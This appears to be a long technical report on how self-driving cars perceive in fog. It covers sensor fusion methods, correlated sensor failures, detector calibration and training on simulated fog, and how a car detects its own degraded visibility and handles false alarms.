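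In **late fusion**, each sensor has its own software that detects objects and lists them with positions, sizes and confidence scores. Other software then matches the entries that seem to describe the same object. It typically takes the object's type and shape from the camera and lidar and its speed from the radar, then tracks the merged object over time.

In the fog, two of the sensors detect nothing, and the radar detects the van only as a stationary object of uncertain width. If the software requires two sensors to agree, it ignores the van. If it accepts a detection from any one sensor, it brakes for the van but also for the radar's false objects.

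Weighing the reports by probability is better, provided the probabilities are right for the weather. Suppose the radar's report alone implies a 50% chance of a van. In clear air, the lidar misses a van at 60 metres once in 100 times and almost never reports one that isn't there. If the lidar reports nothing, the chance of a van falls from 50% to about 1%, and ignoring the radar is reasonable. In this fog, the lidar would report nothing whether or not there was a van, so the chance stays at 50%. Software that still uses the clear-air miss rate will calculate about 1% and keep the car at the same speed.

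Srivastav and Mandal describe a related weakness. Matching software that has learned to rely on lidar for shapes may keep giving little weight to the radar's shapes in bad weather, even when they are better than the lidar's.

**Early fusion** combines the sensors' raw data. The software first corrects for differences in the sensors' positions and timing. It may then give each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel and add the radar's points to the same cloud. One neural network searches the combined data for objects, so it can use faint evidence that separate detectors would have discarded.

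If the fog removes the lidar points on the van, however, the system has nothing to attach the van's camera pixels to. A few radar points remain, but a network trained in clear air, where a van returns hundreds of lidar points, may treat them as clutter.

**Feature-level fusion** lies between the two. Each sensor's data passes through its own layers of a network, which convert it into features, numbers that describe such things as edges and surfaces. The software places the features from all the sensors on a common map of the road as seen from above, and the final layers find objects in the combined map. (Usage varies, and Srivastav and Mandal count this as early fusion.)

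The network still extracts features from a grey camera image and fills the camera's part of the map with them, in the same form as features from a clear image. The final layers then combine them with the good radar data, unless some part of the network has learned to give them less weight.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured how much harm this can do. They added a camera to L4DR and 3D-LRF, two systems that already combined lidar and 4D radar, and tested them on K-Radar, a dataset recorded on Korean roads in many kinds of weather. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A reported car counted as correct if its outline, seen from above, overlapped enough with the real car's.

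When snow, rain or fog obscured the whole camera image, adding the camera and retraining lowered the scores of both systems, L4DR from 59.0 to 55.6 and 3D-LRF from 38.8 to 25.4.

Park and colleagues then trained the network to estimate how reliable each part of the image was. They labelled each recording's images as clean, partly obscured or wholly obscured, and used the labels to teach the network to recognise when camera features matched the lidar and radar features at the same place. The match scores became training targets for a reliability map. A region that the map rates as useless keeps only 20% of its strength. With wholly obscured images, this brought the scores back to 59.0 and 38.4, about what lidar and radar had achieved without the camera.

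A network that had such a map but no training targets for it did worse than one with no map, so giving software the means to discount a sensor is not enough. The method also rates only the camera, using lidar and radar as the reference. Extending it to rate those sensors is future work.

Large general-purpose models do not yet solve the problem either. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process both images and text on camera, lidar and radar data from K-Radar. The models judged poorly how well each sensor could observe an object.

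A simpler approach is to switch sensors instead of blending them. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on a ground robot in smoke-filled tunnels in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*. The robot switched to estimating its position from radar when the lidar data stopped resembling normal data or no new scan had arrived for 1.5 seconds. It kept producing position estimates when smoke corrupted the lidar data and when the data stopped, but there was no independent record of its true path to check them against. The software averaged its warning score over 50 scans, which took about ten seconds at the robot's scanning rate, long enough for a car at 108 km/h to travel 300 metres.

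### Results in real fog

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large test of fusion in natural fog. The team recorded 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which flashes a laser and opens its shutter only after the light reflected by nearby fog has passed. The labelled data include about 1,000 frames in dense fog, with visibility below 100 metres, and another 1,000 in light fog.

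Earlier fusion methods assumed that an object in one sensor's data would also appear in another's. Bijelic and colleagues found that when weather degraded the sensors unequally, such methods could do worse than a single sensor. Their network exchanged features between the sensors at several stages and weighted them by entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. An even grey patch has low entropy, so the network gives it little weight. Entropy is an imperfect guide to reliability because false lidar points can also be quite varied.

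The network, trained only on clear-weather data, still beat the other fusion methods by more than 8 points of average precision in the hardest scenes. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (Chaar and Weidl, 2026) gives the network's score in heavy fog as 76.69.

K-Radar has since made it possible to test 4D radar. The table shows some of the fog results from Park and colleagues. The last column uses a stricter test, in which the height of the reported car must also be right.

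| System | Sensors | Fog score, seen from above | Fog score, in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobuRCDet | camera, radar | 69.2 | 43.0 |
| RobuRCDet with lidar added | camera, lidar, radar | 88.6 | 63.6 |
| 3D-LRF | lidar, radar | 81.8 | 40.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera, no reliability map | camera, lidar, radar | 75.8 | 49.0 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability map | camera, lidar, radar | 82.3 | 46.5 |
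| L4DR | lidar, radar | 89.7 | 73.2 |
| L4DR with camera, no reliability map | camera, lidar, radar | 89.4 | 68.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability map | camera, lidar, radar | 93.9 | 79.3 |

These scores compare systems on the same foggy scenes but do not measure the effect of fog. L4DR, a design from 2025, scores 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal weather, presumably because the foggy scenes were easier. The test covered saloon cars up to 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to either side, and grouped the results by type of weather instead of visibility.

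Adding lidar to RobuRCDet's camera and radar raised its score by almost 20 points. The lidar must have received echoes from many of the cars, so much of this fog was probably thinner than the fog that hides the van. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) adds that many tests of lidar–radar fusion use the same kinds of weather for training and testing, so a good fog score may partly reflect training on similar fog.

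In simulations, which can include denser fog, radar has helped surprisingly little. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a system that combined camera and lidar, average precision rose from 76.8 to 77.8 in light fog, from 76.1 to 77.3 in moderate fog and from 65.5 to 66.3 in dense fog. The simulated fog did not degrade the radar data, even when visibility was 50 metres, but a sensor that works in fog improves the result only as far as its coverage and the fusion software allow. This radar faced forwards, covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles and did not record how strongly each object reflected.

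### When two sensors fail together

Engineers often justify a second sensor by multiplying probabilities. If two sensors each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose fog is present 1% of the time and raises each sensor's miss rate to 5%. To keep the overall average at one in 1,000, the rate in clear air must be about 0.05%. The chance that both miss is then:

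0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.000505² ≈ 0.000025

The two sensors now miss the same object about 25 times in a million instead of once, and 99% of those double misses happen in fog. Neither sensor has become worse on average, so testing them separately would not reveal the increase. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail.

The figure of 25 still assumes that the two sensors' misses are independent within the fog. In practice, a dark, distant van is hard for both sensors to detect. If both always missed the same objects in fog, the figure would rise to about 500 in a million.

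Rare fog can matter as much as common fog if it is thick enough. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical North American driving. If both sensors missed every object in that fog, it alone would cause 100 double misses per million objects.

A third sensor helps most if fog doesn't affect it. In the original example, if the third sensor were another optical one with the same miss rates as the first two, all three sensors would miss about 1.3 objects in a million. If it were a radar that misses one object in 100 in any weather, all three would miss about 0.25 in a million. The radar misses ten times as many objects as the optical sensor on average, but adding it leaves about a fifth as many triple misses because fog doesn't make it miss more often.

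Radar shares some weaknesses with the other sensors. Heavy rain degrades all of them to some degree, and they may share a clock or a power supply. A single fusion network is another shared part. If it has learned to discard radar echoes that the lidar doesn't confirm, fog that disables the lidar effectively disables the radar too, even though the radar still receives the van's echo.

### The dispute over camera-only cars

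Tesla's simplest argument for using only cameras is cost, and Nebot and Berrio Perez's estimate of a tenfold difference in hardware cost supports it. But the argument applies much more to lidar than to radar. Srivastav and Mandal rate spinning lidar as expensive, solid-state lidar and 4D radar as moderately priced, and 3D radar as cheap. They expect fully self-driving vehicles to use both lidar and radar, and ordinary electric cars to use radar, sometimes with a solid-state lidar. Srivastav worked at Zoox, a robotaxi company, when their review appeared, so their forecast is not neutral.

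Tesla also argues that sensors conflict. In 2021, as the company was dropping radar, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on Twitter that software must choose which sensor to rely on when radar and camera readings conflict, and that cameras are more precise. In 2025 he claimed that such conflicts make cars with lidar and radar less safe.

The stationary-object problem partly supports this argument. A car that brakes for a bridge because of a radar echo endangers the driver behind, and most car radars in 2021 could not measure height. The K-Radar results also confirm that an extra sensor can make perception worse, although in that experiment the sensor was the camera. A reliability map removed nearly all of the harm, which suggests that conflicts between sensors can be handled in the fusion software and are a weak reason to remove sensors.

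Companies that use lidar and radar, such as Waymo, reply that sensors based on different physical principles fail in different conditions. In fog, physics strongly supports this argument for radar, but much less for lidar, which depends on light as cameras do. This evidence does not provide a crash rate in fog for cars with or without these sensors.

Removing the radar ends the disagreement between sensors but does not help the car detect the van. The disagreement was useful because a strong radar echo from a place where the camera records only grey is a sign that one of the two is not working properly. Several cameras pointed at the same fog bank will produce matching images and all miss the van. A camera-only car can still be safe in fog if it slows enough to stop within the distance it can see, as a careful human driver does. Radar would give it a second chance to detect the van if it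 had not slowed enough.

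## What neural networks make of degraded data

A self-driving car's perception software usually relies on neural networks, whatever sensors the car carries. Fog can cause a network to make errors by removing information it needs, or by leaving that information in a form the network has not learned to interpret. More training can help only with the second problem, so its benefit depends on how much of the performance loss in fog comes from unfamiliar data.

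### Distribution shift

To train a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, developers collect perhaps a million images, and people draw a box around every pedestrian. Training software compares the network's boxes with the ones people drew and adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, to reduce the difference. Nobody specifies what a pedestrian looks like, so the network comes to rely on whatever patterns best separate pedestrians from everything else in those images, such as the sharp vertical edges of legs or the shadow at a person's feet.

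A network trained on images that nearly all come from clear days learns patterns that depend on clear air. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 25 metres away keeps only 22% of the original contrast and casts no shadow, because the fog scatters the sunlight. A person looking at the image can probably still find the pedestrian, but the network may not, because the edges are much fainter than the ones it learned from. A difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. A network can score well on every clear-weather test and still be vulnerable to it.

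Panwar and colleagues tested YOLOv8-m, a widely used camera detector, on their simulated FogDrive dataset. Trained on clear images, it scored an average precision of 69.2 in clear weather and 27.2 in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. A second YOLOv8-m, trained on that fog, scored 64.7 on the same foggy images. At least in simulation, therefore, about 90% of the loss came from the first detector's unfamiliarity with fog.

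### From a foggy frame to a wrong list of objects

Suppose a camera records a frame in the same fog, with a pedestrian in a dark coat 40 metres ahead. About 9% of the pedestrian's contrast remains. The network's early layers respond to edges and patches of brightness, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The final layers output thousands of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.5. The pedestrian's box might have scored 0.9 in clear air, but the faint edges produce a score of only 0.3. The software therefore discards it, and the planning software receives the same list as it would if the road were empty.

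In FogDrive, fog worsens detection mainly by causing missed objects. The clear-weather detector found 62% of the vehicles in clear images and 25% in the densest fog. The share of its reports that were correct fell much less, from 81% to 69%. A lower threshold would recover some of the missed vehicles but also produce more false reports.

Phantom objects are more of a problem for lidar. In clear air, a cluster of points above the road is nearly always something solid, so a network trained in those conditions may draw a box around the false points that fog creates. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) shows an example from real dense fog in which a detector trained in clear weather reported more false objects than one trained on simulated fog. Exhaust smoke causes similar false points, according to the same paper.

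The network may also find a real object but place it at the wrong distance. Distance can be estimated from a single camera using an object's apparent size. With a typical lens, a person 1.7 metres tall might appear 42 pixels high at 40 metres. If fog hides the person's lower legs against the road and the network draws a box only 34 pixels high, the same calculation gives about 50 metres. With lidar, the reported point may lie in the fog instead of on the object.

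Benchmarks often hide distance errors. Under a common rule, a three-dimensional box counts as correct only if the volume it shares with the true box is at least half the volume they cover together. For a car 4.5 metres long, an otherwise perfect box fails this test if it is more than 1.5 metres too far forward or back. The benchmark then records a missed car and a false detection, even though the detector found the car.

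### Why confidence need not fall

A confidence score is not a measurement of image quality. In a typical detector, the final layer adds up the evidence for and against an object to give a total, z, and converts it into a score:

confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Suppose a metal post stands beside the road. In clear air, its upright outline contributes +3 to the total for "pedestrian", and its smooth, shiny surface contributes −4. The total is −1 and the confidence is 0.27, so the software rejects the box. Fog blurs the surface more than the outline, and the contributions become +2 and −1. The total is now +1, and the network's confidence that the post is a pedestrian has risen to 0.73 even though the image is worse.

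When a network misses an object, it may not produce a low confidence score that would reveal the error. If fog has hidden a van, that part of the image looks like empty background, and the network can classify it as background with high confidence.

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of reports with a score of 0.8, about 80% of which should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers group a detector's reports by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

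ECE = Σ (n/N)·|accuracy − confidence|

For each group, n is the number of reports, accuracy is the share that are correct, and confidence is their average score. N is the total number of reports. Suppose a detector makes 100 reports. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.9, and 80% of them are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6, and 40% of them are correct. The detector's ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

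*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with the modern form of this measure and with the finding that deep networks are systematically overconfident. Averaging several networks does not reliably fix this, since *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that such a group was also overconfident. Adjusting the scores after training reduced the overconfidence.

Bad weather affects some detectors' calibration more than others'. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear daytime scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO detectors kept a low expected calibration error (ECE) in all conditions. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. A detector based on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, had an ECE of 0.44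 in clear weather and more than 0.53 in all the other conditions.

Even a low ECE offers limited reassurance, because it is calculated only from the objects that a detector reports. A detector that finds one pedestrian in ten, and is right each time with a confidence near 1, has an excellent ECE. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which adjusting the confidence scores improved calibration on artificially foggy images, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. It also points out that a threshold chosen on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions. Correcting the scores for fog normally requires labelled images taken in fog, which are scarce.

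### How much detection falls as fog thickens

The table shows average precision for detectors trained in clear weather and for the same types of detector trained with simulated fog. Chaar and Weidl added artificial fog to real images from Waymo's public dataset and tested a newer YOLO model. Hahner and colleagues tested how well PV-RCNN, a lidar detector, detected cars in natural fog that Bijelic and colleagues had recorded in northern Europe.

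| Test | Conditions | Trained in clear weather | Trained with simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panwar and colleagues, camera | clear, simulated | 69.2 | – |
| | simulated fog, 165 m | 56.1 | 69.3 |
| | simulated fog, 100 m | 45.9 | 71.6 |
| | simulated fog, 50 m | 27.2 | 64.7 |
| Chaar and Weidl, camera | clear, real | 42.4 | – |
| | simulated fog, 100 m | 33.8 | 39.7 |
| | simulated fog, 50 m | 25.5 | 35.8 |
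| | simulated fog, 33 m | 18.8 | 32.4 |
| | simulated fog, 25 m | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| Hahner and colleagues, lidar | clear, real | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| | real light fog | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| | real dense fog | 46.0 | 47.4 |

Scores from different tests are not comparable because the objects and scoring rules differ. In each of the two simulated tests, only the fog changes between runs of the same scenes, so the fog alone explains the drop in scores. In the lidar test, the natural fog scenes had different roads and traffic, which may explain part of the drop.

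In FogDrive, training on fog with a visibility of 100 metres raised the score above its clear-weather level. Panwar and colleagues explain that all the labelled vehicles are within 100 metres, so this fog fades the distracting background without hiding the vehicles. The dataset has no labelled pedestrians.

Training on fog can make a detector worse in clear weather. Chaar and Weidl's detector for the thickest fog scored only 26.8 on clear images, against 42.4 for the clear-weather detector. Even in the thickest fog, it did worse than a detector trained on fog with a visibility of 50 metres, which scored 29.3. Chaar and Weidl suggest using separate detectors for clear weather, light fog and moderate fog, but the car would then have to estimate the fog's density to choose between them.

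Removing the fog from the image before detection works less well than training the detector on fog. In the densest FogDrive fog, a contrast-enhancing method from 2009 raised the clear-weather detector's score from 27.2 to 43.8, compared with 64.7 from training on fog. A neural network fine-tuned to remove fog produced images much closer to the clear originals, but they gave the detector no advantage over the older method.

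Yan and colleagues' benchmark, ObsDriveBench, uses real weather, but the models tested on it answer questions instead of drawing boxes around objects. When asked how well a given sensor could observe an object, GPT-5 answered 39.6% of questions correctly in normal weather and 37.8% in fog, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56.2% and 57.4% correctly. Fog made little difference because both models were already poor at the task. Across all conditions, GPT-5 chose a suitably cautious action in 92% of cases and Gemini in nearly 100%, but they identified the source of the danger in only 53% and 68%, respectively. Gemini's results need some caution because Yan and colleagues also used that model to refine the labels, although people checked the final questions.

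### How to add fog to clear data

Software can add fog to a camera image with the Koschmieder model, which fades each pixel towards the colour of the fog, more strongly the farther away the object it shows. This requires a distance for every pixel. A simulator such as the one behind FogDrive supplies exact distances. For real photographs, another neural network usually has to estimate them, and its errors make the fog less accurate. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, found that one estimation method placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave it unnaturally clear. They chose another method and matched the fog's brightness to more than 2,000 real foggy images.

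For lidar, there is no established standard. Panwar and colleagues and Mohamed and Huang both used a method from Hahner and colleagues, which changes a clear-weather point cloud one point at a time:

1. It reduces the strength of the point's echo by exp(−2βR), the loss on the way out and back. For a point 30 metres away in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, 2.7% remains.
2. It calculates the backscatter from the fog along the same beam, in steps of 10 centimetres, and finds where it is strongest.
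3. If this backscatter is weaker than the reduced echo, the point stays where it is with its new strength. Otherwise, the software moves the point to the fog's peak, with some random variation so that the false points do not form a perfect ring.

The method assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. It can also alter only points that the lidar recorded in clear air, so it cannot add false points for beams that returned none, such as those aimed at the sky. In real fog, many of the false points appear where the lidar is aimed at open space.

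Ikeda and colleagues have built a more detailed simulator, in which fog drifts from a source, spreads out and thins, and light can scatter several times before reaching the lidar. They have produced 12,000 simulated frames for training but have yet to test how well the training carries over to their real recordings.

### How well simulated training transfers to real fog

Training on simulated fog has improved detection far less in real fog than in simulation. Hahner and colleagues trained five lidar detectors with simulated fog, and all five got better at finding cars in real dense fog, but by only 1.0 to 4.6 points. PV-RCNN, which had scored 31 points lower in dense fog than in clear weather, gained 1.4 points. Its score for pedestrians fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.7, while another detector, PointRCNN, improved from 38.4 to 43.5.

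Mohamed and Huang found no benefit from training camera detectors only on simulated fog. They used 270,000 images from the Waymo dataset to train one detector on clear scenes, one on fog with a visibility of 150 metres and one on a mixture of visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. On 1,140 images of real fog from the collection by Bijelic and colleagues, the clear-weather detector scored 6.5, while the two trained on simulated fog scored 6.3 and 5.9.

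All three scores are very low, partly because of the fog and partly because the test images come from different cameras on another continent. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy images scored 25.5 on images held back for testing. This suggests that a small number of relevant images can help a detector more than a very large number of others, although some of the benefit may come from familiar cameras and roads rather than from real fog.

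The learning rate sets how strongly each example changes the weights. At the usual rate, training on simulated fog and then on the real images lowered the score. At ten times that rate, the two Waymo-based versions reached 25.7 and 26.1. Fog that looks more realistic to people is evidently not always better for training a detector. The largest improvement, 1.2 points, came from an older simulated dataset, Multifog KITTI, although in Mohamed and Huang's comparison of image pairs, people judged the new fog more realistic than that of Multifog KITTI 93% of the time.

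The simulations leave out other effects of weather. Real fog diffuses sunlight, so a foggy street has no hard shadows. An image taken in sunshine keeps its shadows when software adds fog. Drivers in real fog also switch on their lights, and the road may be wet. A network trained on simulated fog may learn patterns that don't exist in real fog.

### Why real fog data are scarce

Recording more real fog instead is difficult because there is little of it. If thick fog makes up 0.01% of North American driving, as in the estimate mentioned earlier, a car would spend about an hour in it for every 10,000 hours on the road. Fog is also local, and Ikeda and colleagues note that robotaxi services are concentrated in warm cities with clear weather. Fewer people are also out when it is foggy. The dense-fog test used by Hahner and colleagues contains 786 scenes with 1,186 cars and 490 pedestrians, but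 only 28 cyclists.

Labelling is even harder, because people cannot draw accurate boxes around pedestrians they cannot see. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives this as a reason for using simulated fog. Ikeda and colleagues could label their foggy car park using recordings of it in clear air, but this works only if nothing moves, so it cannot be done in ordinary traffic. If the labels omit a hidden pedestrian, a detector is not penalised for missing that pedestrian too, so scores in real fog may be too high.

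Most real datasets lack visibility measurements. A single visibility figure would not describe every part of a scene, because one pedestrian may stand in a thick patch of fog while another, equally far away, is in fairly clear air.

### Would more data from the fleet close the gap?

A large fleet could overcome some of this scarcity. If its cars together drove 100 million kilometres a month and 0.01% of that was in thick fog, they would cover 10,000 kilometres in thick fog each month, as much as Bijelic and colleagues drove in all weathers. Some of the labelling could be automatic, because a pedestrian who is invisible at 60 metres may be obvious at 20, and software could then work backwards to label the earlier frames. Mohamed and Huang's experiment with roughly 800 real images also suggests that relevant data can make a large difference.

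Each additional training image helps less than the last. When Mohamed and Huang increased their training set from about 27,000 clear images to 270,000, the score for detecting pedestrians in clear weather rose from 30.3 to 34.9. In FogDrive's densest fog, the lidar received almost nothing from beyond 36 metres. Two detectors trained there on 2.5 times as many foggy scenes scored 2 to 3 points lower than with the smaller set. Panwar and colleagues conclude that this limit is physical and that more training data cannot overcome it.

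A fleet's data are also selective. Cars that stay out of fog record none of it, and cars that slow down in fog record few of the situations a faster car would face. Automatic labelling would miss a pedestrian who walked away before the car came close enough to detect them.

More fleet data should therefore help most with objects that are faint but still present in the sensor data, such as the pedestrian at 40 metres. It will not help a camera find a dark van at 100 metres in the same fog, because the image contains no trace of the van. The fleet's recordings could also be used to train a network to recognise the fog itself. For that, people would need to label the weather or the visibility, but not draw boxes around objects they cannot see.

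## How a car detects that it cannot see

A car can avoid hitting the van in the fog without detecting it. If the software detects that visibility has fallen to 50 metres, the car can slow down until it is able to stop within that distance, or warn the driver to do so. Degradation detection is a system's ability to detect that its own sensing has become unreliable. In one respect this is easier than detecting the van, because fog changes the whole image and usually lasts for many frames. But cars do not normally carry an instrument that measures visibility, so the software has to infer it, mostly from the same sensors that the fog is degrading.

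### Estimating visibility from camera images

Software can use the Koschmieder model in reverse, starting from a foggy image and working back to the extinction coefficient, β. Lane markings are convenient for this because the paint and the asphalt look much the same every few metres, and the software can calculate each marking's distance from the camera's height and angle. At distance d, the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt is its clear-air value multiplied by exp(−βd). The fog adds equal brightness to both, so its own brightness cancels out. If the differences at distances d₁ and d₂ are Δ₁ and Δ₂, then:

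β = ln(Δ₁/Δ₂)/(d₂ − d₁)

Suppose the difference is 60 brightness levels at 15 metres and 18 at 35 metres. The ratio is 3.3 and its natural logarithm is 1.2. Dividing that by the 20 metres between the two distances gives a β of 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres.

The method fails when the markings differ in contrast for a reason other than fog. If the air is clear but traffic has worn the farther marking to half the contrast of the nearer one, the formula gives a visibility of about 86 metres, and the car wrongly detects fog. Averaging over many markings reduces this error. Where the road has no markings or traffic hides them, the software has to measure something else. At night, the car's own headlights light the markings unevenly, which breaks the assumption that paint looks equally bright at every distance.

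Developers can instead train a neural network on images that people have labelled as showing clear conditions, fog, dust or glare. Tesla appears to do this. In its July 2026 letter to the company, NHTSA asks for the training data and classification thresholds of two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Such a network can use any visual sign of fog, such as halos around lamps, but it is as vulnerable to unfamiliar data as the network that detects pedestrians. If its training images contain little dust, it may not recognise a dust cloud.

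Glare needs a separate check because, unlike fog, it doesn't reduce contrast steadily with distance. Software can count the pixels at maximum brightness, but the count can be the same whether those pixels cover empty sky or the vehicle in front.

All of these methods work best once the car is in the fog. A fog bank 200 metres ahead is a pale patch that may look like bright sky or the back of a white lorry.

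### Counting lidar returns

In fog, a lidar records fewer distant points and weaker echoes, and some models also record a cluster of false points close to the sensor. Software can detect these changes without identifying any objects.

The robot that Mukherjee and colleagues drove through smoke-filled tunnels used twelve measurements per scan to detect when it could not see. These included the number of returned points, the number of three-metre cubes of space that contained at least one point, how densely the points filled those cubes, and the typical strength of the echoes. The software passed the measurements from 100 consecutive scans, about 20 seconds of data, to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The researchers trained the network only on scans from clean air. It reconstructs familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly,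 so the reconstruction error can serve as a warning score.

Nobody has to collect or label examples of smoke for this method, but its score measures unfamiliarity, which can have other causes. For example, a car that leaves a street of buildings for open farmland also loses most of its lidar points. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the shape of the surroundings, the surfaces in them and the robot's own movement can change the same measurements, so they don't rely on any single measurement. However, in dense smoke a reduced set sometimes led to better results than all twelve.

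They set the alarm threshold at the level that 99% of the clean-air errors stayed below. The other 1% exceeded it, which at five scans a second is one every 20 seconds on average, although they would tend to come in bursts. Averaging the score over 50 scans removed these brief peaks but caused the ten-second delay described earlier. The robot made no unnecessary switch to radar in two runs through clean air, but the autoencoder had trained on data from one of them, so only the other was a fresh test. Both runs were also in a tunnel, which varies far less than the roads a car might use in a day.

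Lidar statistics can't help a car without lidar, and they don't directly give a safe speed. A low point count shows that something has changed, but software still has to work out how far away the car could detect a dark van.

### Comparing sensors

One of the twelve measurements was the distance between two estimates of the robot's position, one calculated from lidar and the other from radar. In clean air the two stayed close together. A growing gap shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. Mukherjee and colleagues could attribute the error to the lidar because they knew that smoke barely affects radar.

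A car can make a similar comparison with objects. If the radar repeatedly detects something that the camera should also detect but does not, the camera may be blind. However, a radar reflection from a crash barrier can produce the same mismatch in clear air. And if the road ahead is empty, the sensors agree in any weather, because there is nothing to detect. The comparison may therefore give its first warning only when there is already an obstacle ahead.

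Comparing sensors of the same kind reveals less. Two forward cameras will disagree if mud covers one of them, but not in fog, which affects both alike.

### Uncertainty and weather reports

Perception software produces confidence scores, and low scores across many frames can indicate bad visibility. Developers can also run several networks on the same image and measure how much their outputs differ. Both methods work for objects that fog has made faint, but not for a van that it hides completely, since every network may label the area as background with high confidence.

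The distance at which the software first detects objects may be more informative than the confidence scores. If it usually detects oncoming cars at 200 metres and now detects them only at 50, visibility has probably fallen. But this method needs regular traffic, which a quiet road at dawn, when fog is common, may not provide.

Weather stations and forecasts don't depend on the car's sensors, so fog cannot corrupt them, and they can warn the car before it reaches bad weather. But they are too coarse to locate a fog bank a few hundred metres long, and no station will report the dust behind a particular lorry. Glare is partly predictable without a weather report, since software can calculate the sun's position from the time and compare it with the direction of the road, though it still has to find out whether clouds are covering the sun.

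### Why most alarms can be false

Each method produces a score, and a designer has to choose how high the score must be before the car raises an alarm. Suppose dense fog is present in 0.5% of checks, and the detector raises an alarm in 95% of the checks with fog and 1% of those without it. Out of 100,000 checks, 500 are in fog, and the detector catches 475 of them. The other 99,500 are in clear air and produce 995 false alarms. Of the 1,470 alarms in total, 68% are false.

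In general, if p is the share of checks with fog, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are true = pD/(pD + (1 − p)F)

Because fog is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, which makes its alarms hard to believe. The rarity of fog also limits the training data.

In a laboratory test where half of the images show fog, 99% of the same detector's alarms will be true. A developer can accurately report that figure, but it doesn't describe what a driver will experience.

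Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more fog. The table shows the size of both effects, assuming that the scores in clear air and in fog follow bell curves of equal width. The second row is the detector just described.

| False-alarm rate | Foggy checks caught | Foggy checks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 5 | 4,975 | 91% |
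| 1% | 475 | 25 | 995 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 405 | 95 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 200 | 10 | 3% |

Moving from the second row to the fourth removes 99% of the false alarms and makes the detector miss eight times as much fog.

A car can also reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated detections. If it checks once a second and requires three positive results in a row, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to one in a million, provided the errors are independent. The detection rate falls to 86%, and at 108 km/h the car travels 60 metres in the two extra seconds. In practice the errors are not independent, because a worn stretch of lane markings can last for kilometres and will produce the same error at every check.

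Weather data help even though they are imprecise. If the local forecast raises the chance of fog from 0.5% to 10%, 91% of the same detector's alarms are correct, with no change to the threshold. The designer could use a low threshold when the forecast mentions fog and a higher one otherwise, but the car would then be slower to recognise fog that nobody had forecast.

### The pressure to quiet the alarm

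A fog detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, the detector raises about 2.1 false alarms for each foggy check it catches, so its alarms do more good than harm on average if missing the fog is more than 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing fog that may hide a stopped van is surely much worse than that.

This calculation assumes that drivers respond to every alarm. If the car checks once a minute and its owner drives an hour a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about four false alarms a week, and the owner may learn to ignore the alarms. If drivers heed 40% of the warnings from a detector that catches 95% of the fog, the warnings protect them in only 38% of fog cases.

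Designers also notice false alarms sooner than missed fog. Every owner experiences false alarms, and many will complain. When the detector misses a fog bank, the car usually drives through safely because there is no stopped vehicle in it, and nobody learns that the detector failed. A designer who responds to the complaints will therefore raise the detection threshold, and this will look like an improvement in the daily data.

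The pressure to avoid false alarms is stronger if the car slows down or brakes by itself, because braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. *NHTSA*, an article in the truck drivers' magazine Land Line, describes an investigation that began in May 2023 into Freightliner lorries whose emergency braking activated with nothing in the way. There were 18 complaints, and in some cases the lorry stopped completely in a traffic lane. The article also mentions drivers who blamed false braking on the shadow of an overpass.

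A designer can make the warning less intrusive without changing the detector's threshold, for example by replacing a chime with a message on a screen. The detector's error rates stay the same, but fewer drivers notice the warning when it is correct, because a driver who is watching the road can hear a chime but may overlook a message.

FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that a proposed American rule would set procedures for verifying that automatic emergency braking systems detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Such a test might not cover fog, because nothing in the car malfunctions in the ordinary sense. The proposal would also give major manufacturers until September 2031 to comply with the braking standard.

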